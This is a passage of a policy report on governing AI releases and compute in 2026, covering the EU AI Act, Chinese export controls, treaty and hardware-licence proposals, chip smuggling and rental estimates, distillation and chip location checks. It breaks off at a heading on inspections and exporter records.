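The EU's AI Act comes closest to penalising a developer for an unsafe release. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that breaks the rules or refuses such a request faces a fine of up to €15m, or up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

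The Act covers models supplied for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so it can apply to a free download. Open-source developers are exempt from some requirements, including the duty to appoint a representative in the EU, unless their model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The largest Chinese training runs have used about twice that, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so K3 may well exceed the threshold.

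Providers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. A developer can therefore avoid a penalty by preparing its release more carefully, an option it does not have under the American chip rules.

The Commission would have trouble enforcing a fine against a Chinese company with no money or staff in Europe. It could threaten the company's European sales, but a developer that earns little there might accept even a fine that was sure to be imposed. A recall would not recover copies that people had already downloaded, and these powers apply to the model's provider, not to every website that hosts the file.

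Developers can also exclude Europe from a release. Meta's licences for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, two families of open-weight models, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. If a developer used such a licence to avoid safety testing, a careful European company would obey it, but a criminal in Paris could still download the model, and one in São Paulo could use it to attack a French hospital.

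### China's controls on what its developers release

The Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer before it releases a model. Hogue-Spears explains in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the government already requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for many AI services offered to the public in China. Those requirements regulate services inside China, and much of the review concerns political content, so they aren't designed for weights that foreigners download. In July 2026, however, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models.

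On 16 October the ministry proposed formal export controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the draft would ban exports of certain AI tools for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Developers would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

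- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the first threshold, but four, including K3, had crossed the second. A developer could avoid the size test by building a slightly smaller model, though the vague ranking test might still cover it.

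The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. The ministry has suggested that open-source releases might qualify for automatic approval, but without the final rules, a developer cannot be sure whether it would need a licence to upload a new model for the first time. The ministry would let foreigners use restricted models through apps and APIs, but would control the installation of those models on foreign servers. By contrast, the American order against Anthropic required a licence even for remote use.

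Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described China's expanded export controls on AI as a proposal on 3 December. But a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately in October. This duty covers licensing model weights to foreign users, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). ChinaTalk thinks the registration form's question about exports made without a contract may refer to open-source releases.

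Several developers became more cautious that autumn. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. These changes reduced what an attacker could download, which a fine after publication would not do.

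The timing suggests the proposed ban had some influence, but other explanations are plausible. Z.ai reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing it in August, two months before the proposal. Alibaba may have wanted to charge for its best model, and Tencent's chief AI scientist said publicly that such models would soon be able to do real harm. The Chinese government also has its own reasons for the controls, including keeping valuable technology in China, so it may not restrict a model just because foreigners consider it dangerous.

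### What could have changed the Kimi K3 release

The table applies these powers to Moonshot, together with American control over the chips it might rent.

| Measure | Cost to Moonshot | Effect on downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off rented American chips | Delays to later models | None |
| Entity List entry | Fewer suppliers, with chip purchases already restricted | None |
| Treasury blocking sanctions | Loss of American customers and investors | Many American companies would stop using them |
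| Ban in US government systems | Small | Agencies and perhaps contractors would stop using them |
| Ban in the whole US market | Loss of American customers | Most American companies would stop using them |
| EU fine and market restriction | Up to €15m or 3 per cent of turnover, and lost sales | Little |
| Sanctions on criminal hosts | None | Some criminals would struggle to run them |
| Chinese export ban | Penalties at home | None |

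Access to rented chips may have been the United States' strongest leverage over Moonshot. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that a former OpenAI researcher claimed Moonshot and three other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China may not import. The claim is unproven, but if it's true, a warning in early July that Moonshot would lose those chips unless it improved K3's safeguards could have mattered more than an Entity List entry. BIS did not restrict such rentals until November, and the restriction applied to Chinese labs regardless of how careful they were.

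Blocking sanctions could also have been expensive for Moonshot. Anysphere, an American company, built the Composer 2 model for its Cursor coding tool on a version of Kimi, and sanctions would have put such business at risk. But Bessent tied his July threat to theft through distillation, so Moonshot could not have avoided the threat by testing K3 for another month.

The EU's duties for new general-purpose models were the right kind of condition and had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until six days after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. It could still investigate afterwards, and a fine might influence Moonshot's next release.

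In July 2026, only the Chinese government could have ordered Moonshot not to publish K3's weights and punished it at home for refusing. The government's draft rule came three months later and would not cover K3, because the weights are already public.

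## Proposals to make chips and markets conditional on safe release

Most of the American restrictions in force in 2026 affect careful and reckless developers equally. Several researchers have designed schemes that would tie trade to safety more directly, but no government has adopted one. Some of these schemes would require states to regulate how developers release models, while others would limit training or control who holds the chips.

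### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. Governments would first agree on minimum safety standards, and each state would write them into its own law and appoint a regulator. The organization would then audit each state's laws and check whether officials enforced them.

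Under one proposal, a developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Before training, the developer would tell the regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and either the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks. The regulator would also control access to the finished model and could demand safeguards against unauthorised copying of the weights. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need licences too, and could not serve unlicensed developers. A lab that published a dangerous model without permission would therefore break its own country's law.

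The certificate's value would come from access to trade. Certified states would refuse AI products if any part of the supply chain relied on AI from an uncertified state, and they could also refuse to sell that state advanced chips. In the strongest version, a state would have to put these bans into law to be certified. Governments usually hope that others will take on the burden of punishing an offender, but under this rule a government that kept trading with the offender would risk losing its own certificate.

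Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if it falls short of ICAO standards. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. A state that lost its AI certificate could presumably regain it by fixing the faults and passing another audit.

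Trager and colleagues also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. This increase is good evidence that such pressure can change national laws, but weaker evidence that the laws work, because nobody can measure money laundering well.

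If states are certified, one careless lab could cause every AI company in its country to lose foreign customers, so those companies would have good reason to want a strict regulator. But a careful lab in a badly regulated country would lose its foreign customers however well it behaved.

The import ban would be the hardest part to enforce. If a carmaker used a model from an uncertified state to write some of a car's software, a customs officer could not discover this by inspecting the car. The importing country would need records from the carmaker and its suppliers. Certifiers already track timber from the forest to the shop, but open-weight models would be harder to track because a supplier can easily copy and rename them.

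### Treaties that limit training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears AI could cause human extinction, wants a much stricter agreement. Its draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, would have exceeded it. People could keep using existing models.

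Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, they would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. A small group could therefore break the monitoring rule in secret, but it would struggle to train a forbidden model.

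A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Members would look for violations through inspections, monitoring of electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from states outside the agreement. If they caught anyone working towards superintelligence, they would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then disrupt the project directly.

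This treaty would base sanctions on training, regardless of what the developer planned to do with the model. A lab that trained a large model would break the rules whether it planned to test the model for two years or publish it the next day. Scher and colleagues chose training because a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists, and governments would then also have to monitor everyone able to run it. The treaty would prevent some reckless releases by stopping the models from being trained, but it would not reward developers for releasing permitted models carefully.

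Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had proposed a similar ban on using more than an agreed amount of computation to develop an AI system. Governments would negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce it. Scher and colleagues, who propose their own treaty, accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

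### Treating chips like nuclear material

A non-proliferation agreement would focus on who obtains the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Belfield, an AI governance researcher, for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, while keeping access to civil nuclear technology. A chip agreement could similarly offer hardware to states that accept checks on how they use it.

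In a more confrontational version, exporting countries would keep advanced chips from terrorists and hostile states, while the great powers would deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Either version could keep chips from dangerous actors, but a state that accounted for every chip on its territory could still let its labs publish whatever they liked, unless the agreement also set rules for release.

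### Chips that enforce their own licences

Chips keep working after they are sold, even if the buyer breaks the licence terms, so engineers have proposed building those terms into the hardware. In one design that Ansari describes, security blocks inside the chip hold a usage allowance that falls with each calculation, and the owner needs a valid licence to keep computing. A chip might contain 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

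Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. One enclosure would be easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker would need to defeat only that one. The cheapest option is to adapt the debugging counters that already record operations on H100s, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined cheat.

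These meters only count operations, so a regulator would still have to investigate whether a developer had tested a released model properly, then decide whether to renew the licence. A developer with enough allowance left could publish the model first and face the consequences later. But the threat would be stronger than today's, because the regulator could shut down chips the developer already owned as well as stop it from buying more.

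Ansari argues that governments should aim for chips that reveal tampering to inspectors, because making chips impossible to tamper with is unrealistic. He cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, governments would first have a useful system sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035, and older chips without meters would still be running.

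The table compares the four approaches. Its last column gives the most natural reading of how each would restore access.

| Approach | Who judges a breach | Evidence needed | What is withheld | How access returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State certification | International auditors | Laws, enforcement records and supply-chain records | Chips and export markets | The state fixes the faults and passes an audit |
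| Training treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Inspections, power use, intelligence and interviews | Chips, equipment and eventually wider trade | The state stops the project and lets inspectors confirm it |
| Chip non-proliferation | Exporting states or a treaty body | Records of who holds chips and where | Chips | The buyer accounts for its chips |
| Hardware licence | The licence issuer | Meter readings, plus a separate investigation of any release | Use of chips already sold | The issuer renews the licence |

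### A state that imports its chips

The United Arab Emirates depends on imported chips for its planned Abu Dhabi campus. Suppose an Emirati lab was about to publish the weights of a dangerous model. To keep the country's certificate, the UAE's regulator would have to stop the lab or show that it had punished a breach. Losing the certificate could leave the campus without new chips and shut Emirati AI products out of the largest markets.

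The chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working, however, and the lab could use them to train its next model. Hardware licences would let the issuer stop those chips too. Under the training treaty, inspectors might discover a forbidden run months before the lab had any weights to publish. Under a pure non-proliferation agreement, the UAE would have complied as long as it kept the chips secure.

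### A state that makes its own chips

China is a much harder case. It already faces strict American chip controls, so another threat to withhold chips would add little pressure. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment could slow the growth of China's own chip production, but Chinese manufacturers would not put foreign-controlled meters in their chips unless the Chinese government agreed to the system.

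The import ban would still matter, because China sells large numbers of cars, phones and other goods that may contain Chinese AI. It would be powerful if the United States, the EU and Japan all enforced it, but far weaker if Chinese companies could sell the same goods elsewhere. Members would also lose products that their consumers want, which makes the threat less believable.

China would be more useful as a member of a treaty than as a target of trade restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. To win China's agreement, their proposed treaty would give it equal authority over the rules and its own means of checking American compliance. But if China later broke the treaty, the United States would have few chips left to withhold and would have to rely on much broader sanctions.

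### Whether leading states would exempt their own firms

The states with the most power to enforce these schemes also have the most valuable AI companies. They could demand strict rules for foreign companies and exempt their own. The United States did something similar in November 2026, when it exempted companies headquartered there from the new chip licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries.

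Trager and colleagues recognise that powerful states have divergent interests in AI, whereas their interests in aviation and nuclear power mostly coincide. They suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give them influence over the body that audits their regulators.

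The main safeguard in Trager and colleagues' proposal is that every member would write the trade bans into its own law. If the United States exempted its own labs and lost its certificate, other members would have to stop importing American AI products unless they changed the rules. This is reasonable on paper, but many governments would prefer to change the rules, and Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade of withdrawals. The scheme is therefore a much more credible constraint on middle-sized states than on the United States.

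A government could also avoid certification by taking over a lab's project and calling it defence work, since the scheme covers only civilian systems. This would be a serious gap in a treaty meant to limit capabilities, but a smaller one in a scheme about releases, because armed forces rarely publish their best technology.

The MIRI treaty would make a one-sided exemption harder, because American and Chinese inspectors would watch each other. The two governments could still agree to exempt both countries' companies, and states outside the council would have little power to object.

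### Limits under trade law

The United States, China and the EU all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit discrimination between trading partners. Lawyers disagree about how far those rules cover AI. Assuming they apply, Trager and colleagues argue that certification would be legal because the rules let governments restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protectionism.

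WTO judges assess whether a restriction is necessary by considering:

- how important its purpose is
- how much it contributes to that purpose
- how severely it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

The last question would be awkward for members defending a ban on a whole country's AI products. A careful lab could argue that importing countries should test its model instead of rejecting it because its home regulator is weak. Members could reply that they cannot test every foreign model, or monitor a developer after the test, without a regulator they trust. Their case would be stronger if an international body had written the standard, because WTO rules on technical barriers to trade rely heavily on international standards.

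Governments could also invoke the security exception, which permits any action a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The clause most relevant to civilian AI applies only in wartime or another emergency in international relations. Although the exception's wording appears to let each state decide for itself, a WTO panel ruled in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could review whether such an emergency existed. In December 2022, panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States kept the tariffs and appealed to a WTO body that had no members to hear the case.

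A trade ban would have a firmer legal basis if it carried out a UN Security Council decision, but the United States, China and Russia could each veto that decision. Trager and colleagues expect well-designed controls to pass the necessity test, although they are judging their own proposal. Even if they are wrong, the steel case suggests that a large state could ignore a ruling against it, though a smaller member would have more reason to fear one.

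### How long governments will keep their leverage

All four approaches work best while a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. Barnett works at MIRI and bases his analysis on its draft treaty, so the paper is not independent support for that treaty.

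One danger is that chips will spread too widely for governments to find, through smuggling and ordinary sales. Another is that developers will need fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> in four years. The 16 H100s that the treaty leaves unmonitored could then train it in about three weeks. At the fastest rate, this would be possible in little more than a year. The treaty would therefore also restrict AI research, which is probably its most contentious provision.

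Releasing a catastrophically dangerous model would immediately end much of the leverage. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. If its weights were public, governments would have to watch very small groups of chips everywhere. Barnett adds that a developer that deleted such a model before release still could not prove to other states that no copies remained.

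He gives no date for the loss of control, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He recommends acting early. Governments could restrict small buyers' direct chip purchases and offer them cloud access instead, and keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept inspections. These steps would be far less burdensome than a halt to AI development, but they would also leave more of the world's computing power with a few large companies.

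Ansari also worries about timing. The meters a treaty would need most are among the least developed, and building and distributing them may take as long as chip production stays concentrated. A government that waited for a crisis before funding them would probably get them too late.

Barnett's warning applies most strongly to governments that want to be nearly certain that nobody is training a forbidden model. A government that only wants commercial labs to test their models for longer does not have to find every chip. It needs influence over the labs' main data centres or customers, and it could keep some of that influence after chip production had spread. Import bans depend on the size of the members' markets, so they could remain useful after export controls on chips had lost most of their effect.

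## How controlled chips and model capabilities leak

A government that withholds chips has to stop the buyer from getting them another way. Chinese developers have got around the American controls by buying smuggled chips and renting chips in other countries, and some have tried to order them through subsidiaries abroad. A lab can also obtain a closed model's capabilities by training on its answers or stealing its weights. Leakage makes denial less effective and weakens threats meant to influence a model's release, since a lab that can replace its chips through a broker has less to fear from losing its licensed supply.

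### How smugglers get chips to China

In a typical smuggling operation, a company outside China orders servers and signs a statement saying it will use them itself. It takes delivery in a country such as Malaysia, where most buyers needed no licence until November 2026, and the supplier's records show an ordinary sale to a customer there. The company then sends the servers on to China under a false description. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) lists tea and toys among the labels used.

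Two prosecutions in California involve alleged illegal exports to China through Singapore and Malaysia. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with sending controlled Nvidia chips through freight forwarders in those countries. The alleged shipments began in October 2022, the month the chip controls started, and continued until July 2025. In the second case, the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that more than $300m of servers reached China under false end-user paperwork. Some of the servers held A100s and H100s, and others held high-end gaming cards.

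These are allegations, and investigators reconstructed both routes from shipping and payment records long after the first chips had left. A case against a firm called Hao Global has gone beyond allegations to a plea deal, which put the number of H100s believed to have reached China at 1,776, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The largest alleged scheme involves people affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5bn of servers to a pass-through company. They say the company could not have used or even stored that many, and that it passed most of them to Chinese buyers through brokers. Prosecutors trace $510m of the servers to China, all shipped in April and May 2025.

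People take the risk because of the profits. In one reported deal, servers that cost about $50m from the manufacturer sold for $103m. The last seller in the chain can also advertise openly, because selling these chips is legal inside China.

### Estimating how many chips were smuggled

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but thought the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers considered two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy large orders directly from server makers and send part of each order to China. The researchers guessed a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and had a computer draw thousands of random combinations of values from those ranges.

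The range is so wide because the method multiplies one uncertain number by another. Epoch AI, which used part of the CNAS model in its own estimate, assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers were active in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The two low figures multiply to about 7,800 chips and the two high ones to 1.8 million. Both numbers are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but narrowing the range much would require better information about the sellers.

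CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. That is close to the main estimate, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can claim stock they don't have and more than one can advertise the same servers.

In a newer and larger estimate, Epoch AI puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same computing speed), with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all China's AI computing power at the time. An earlier projection by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, was 452,000.

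Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then be sold in China, so Epoch AI based its figure on separate estimates of each step. Indictments and press reports about diversion suggested 530,000, and reports about the Chinese resale market suggested 700,000. The two estimates are encouragingly close, but they are not fully independent, because journalists investigating one step often learn about the other.

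The estimate from diversion depends heavily on two cases. Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly nine tenths of them come from the Super Micro case and Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. It must also guess what share of smuggling becomes public, and uses a range of 10 to 80 per cent. For example, 200,000 publicly known smuggled chips would imply a true total of 250,000 if the share were 80 per cent and 2 million if it were 10 per cent.

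Trade statistics are another way to look for smuggling. China recorded $3.8bn of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6bn of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers would create such a gap if they lied to Malaysian customs but told the truth to Chinese customs, which has no reason to turn the chips away. Some of the gap may have a legal explanation, since countries often record different origins for goods that pass through a third port.

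Researchers who count only individual shipments find far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4m in all. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7m over about six months, often hidden inside much larger contracts. These records prove that the routes exist, but they cover too little of the trade to show whether the total is nearer 300,000 chips or a million.

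### Renting chips in another country

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad without taking possession of them, which was generally legal until November 2026. Their engineers can use the chips over the internet or bring the data to them in person. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. The export controls would have kept the chips out of China, but not the weights of the models trained on them.

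Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States, but Carnegie thinks they prefer other countries because American officials can gather intelligence more easily at home. BIS had the power to restrict the foreign rentals by attaching conditions to chip exports, but did not use it for years.

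The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projects that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, gives the underlying figures. The institute added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, all measured in H100-equivalents.

| | Remote access | Total supply | Share |
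|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22 per cent |
| 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32 per cent |

The institute puts smuggled chips at about another fifth of the supply, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If smugglers had brought in half that many, the rental share for 2026 would rise only from 22 to 24 per cent. The number of rented chips is the bigger uncertainty, because cloud companies have not had to tell the US government who their customers are. When it published the forecast, the institute was still urging American policymakers to tighten the limits on China's cloud access, so its figure for 2027 presumably assumes no new rule.

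Other estimates vary widely. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 per cent to China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, named remote access and smuggling as the main reasons nobody could measure China's compute precisely. ChinaTalk then thought rented chips made up more than a third of China's supply. By November, in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the estimate had fallen to about a fifth because of a new model, even though Chinese companies had probably been renting more chips in the meantime.

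Rented chips are more useful to a frontier lab than their share of computing power suggests. They tend to be in the large clusters that big training runs need, whereas Chinese factories supply many smaller clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, though it calls these numbers "illustrative, not gospel".

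### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. That business was legal before November 2026. Sending the same chips to China without a licence would have been illegal, but an outsider could not easily tell from the company's purchases whether the chips had stayed in Southeast Asia or gone to China.

The suspicion that Megaspeed smuggled chips comes largely from a gap between the number it imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI used. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment at several sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Smuggling could explain the difference of about 50,000, but so could chips in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had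 not counted. Nvidia said in October 2025 that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe that Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia products.

ChinaTalk reports that the US Commerce and Justice departments have since confirmed a criminal investigation. In November 2026, an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast still described the company as suspected of diverting chips. C4ADS concluded that some of the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

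Megaspeed had not been added to the Entity List by mid-November 2026, and the Commerce Secretary faced criticism for leaving it off. Officials could have listed it without waiting for a trial. But if Megaspeed had only rented out its chips, listing it would have meant punishing it for a business that BIS allowed at the time.

### Buying through foreign subsidiaries

A Chinese company can also try to own chips abroad instead of renting them. A subsidiary that discloses a Chinese parent gains little from being in Malaysia, because the chip rules depend on where the parent is headquartered. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to data that the House released in November 2026. BIS returned every application without acting on it. ChinaTalk calculates that approval would have added about as much computing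 power as all the chips China was then renting.

Subsidiaries are more useful when the Chinese owner is hidden. A company can put the shares in a local partner's name or place several shell companies between itself and the buyer. The supplier then has to trace the connection through corporate records in several countries.

A Chinese company can also own a supplier. Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, is one of Megaspeed's two main sources of Nvidia hardware, according to press reports. A company in the United States can buy chips from another American company without an export licence, because the chips stay in the country. If it sells them abroad, it becomes the exporter and has to decide for itself whether its foreign customer is genuine. ChinaTalk cites a New York Times investigation that found Aivres had shipped more than $5bn of American technology.

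### Distillation

Distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without any controlled hardware crossing a border. A lab opens accounts with the developer of a stronger model and sends the model large numbers of questions, such as programming problems. It keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than paying experts or running long experiments to find out what a good answer looks like.

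Developers often ban the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, and many block users in China, so a lab may have to use false accounts or resellers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might generate, so a developer has to look for patterns across many accounts rather than rely on unusual activity in a single one.

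According to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Anthropic reported further distillation attempts in September and attributed them to several companies, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced Kimi K3's improvements and credits changes to the model's architecture.

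Both American companies have evidence that outsiders cannot check, such as account details and payment records, and both would benefit from rules against their competitors. Anthropic has argued that Chinese labs stay close to the frontier through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls, and that stopping both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Its reports of fake accounts deserve more confidence than this forecast, which depends on how well the Chinese labs would do without copying.

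Distillation can copy some abilities much better than others. A model acquires broad knowledge and skill in pre-training, which takes most of the computing power, and developers then refine it for particular tasks in post-training. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Lin's outlet that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between major releases. A lab can use Claude's answers to train its model to plan coding tasks, for example, but that model must already be strong, and the lab still needs chips to run it for customers.

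Developers have made copying harder by hiding most of a model's reasoning, so users see only the answer and perhaps a summary of the steps. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. No defence can be complete, because developers must still show customers the answers they pay for.

### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the full benefit of its pre-training and post-training without doing either. A thief might bribe an employee, use a stolen password or break into a cloud company that stores a copy. The developer may not notice, because its own copy still works.

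The best-known leaks of model weights came from copies that developers had shared outside the company, not from spying. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In early 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

There is little public evidence that a Chinese lab has obtained the weights of a leading closed American model, though a successful theft might never become public. ChinaTalk expects the November rule to make such theft more tempting, since labs that lose access to rented chips will look for other ways to keep up. Serving a stolen model to millions of people would still take a lot of hardware, but a military hacking unit would need much less.

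### Checking where a chip is

Several proposals, including the Chip Security Act before Congress, would have chips report their location after export. Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data centre, and the chip's owner could fake the signal. Most designs therefore measure how long the chip takes to reply to a message.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so every extra 100 km between the server and the chip adds at least a millisecond to the round trip. A smuggler in China might connect the chip to an approved site in Malaysia by a fast cable and have that site pass on the messages. The longest cable he could hide is

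d = c × (T − T<sub>0</sub>) ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light in fibre, T is the slowest reply the server accepts and T<sub>0</sub> is the fastest reply from a chip at its declared location. If replies from chips at their declared location take between 10 and 15 milliseconds, the smuggler can add 500 km of cable without being detected. Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the data centres that serve Chinese customers, is about 2,600 km from Guangzhou, so even this loose check would expose a chip moved from Johor to Guangzhou, though it could not tell whether a chip was in Hong Kong or Shenzhen.

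In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate this method as highly effective and cheap, because recent chips can already sign messages. Rajaraman and colleagues are more sceptical. Replies pass through the owner's computer and the public internet, where delays vary, so the server must accept slow replies or it will reject chips that are where they should be. They propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package and having a licensed phone company run a private mobile network at each site. Their system rejected every message relayed from 300 km away, whereas ordinary 5G did so only at 2,000 km, but they tested it only in simulations with one chip on an otherwise idle network. Every data centre would also need new chips and a new network.

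A chip's owner can most easily defeat a location check by not letting the chip respond. Nvidia offers software that reports on a chip's status, but it is optional and the owner can remove it. Rajaraman and colleagues would have the chip stop computing unless it keeps passing the check, though a chip that failed could resume after its next successful reply. An earlier design permanently erased the chip's key after one failure, which would eventually have disabled compliant chips too, since about one in a thousand of their replies arrives late.

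Even a perfect location check would not affect renting, because a company in Beijing could train a model on a chip in Johor without moving the chip.

### Inspections and exporter records

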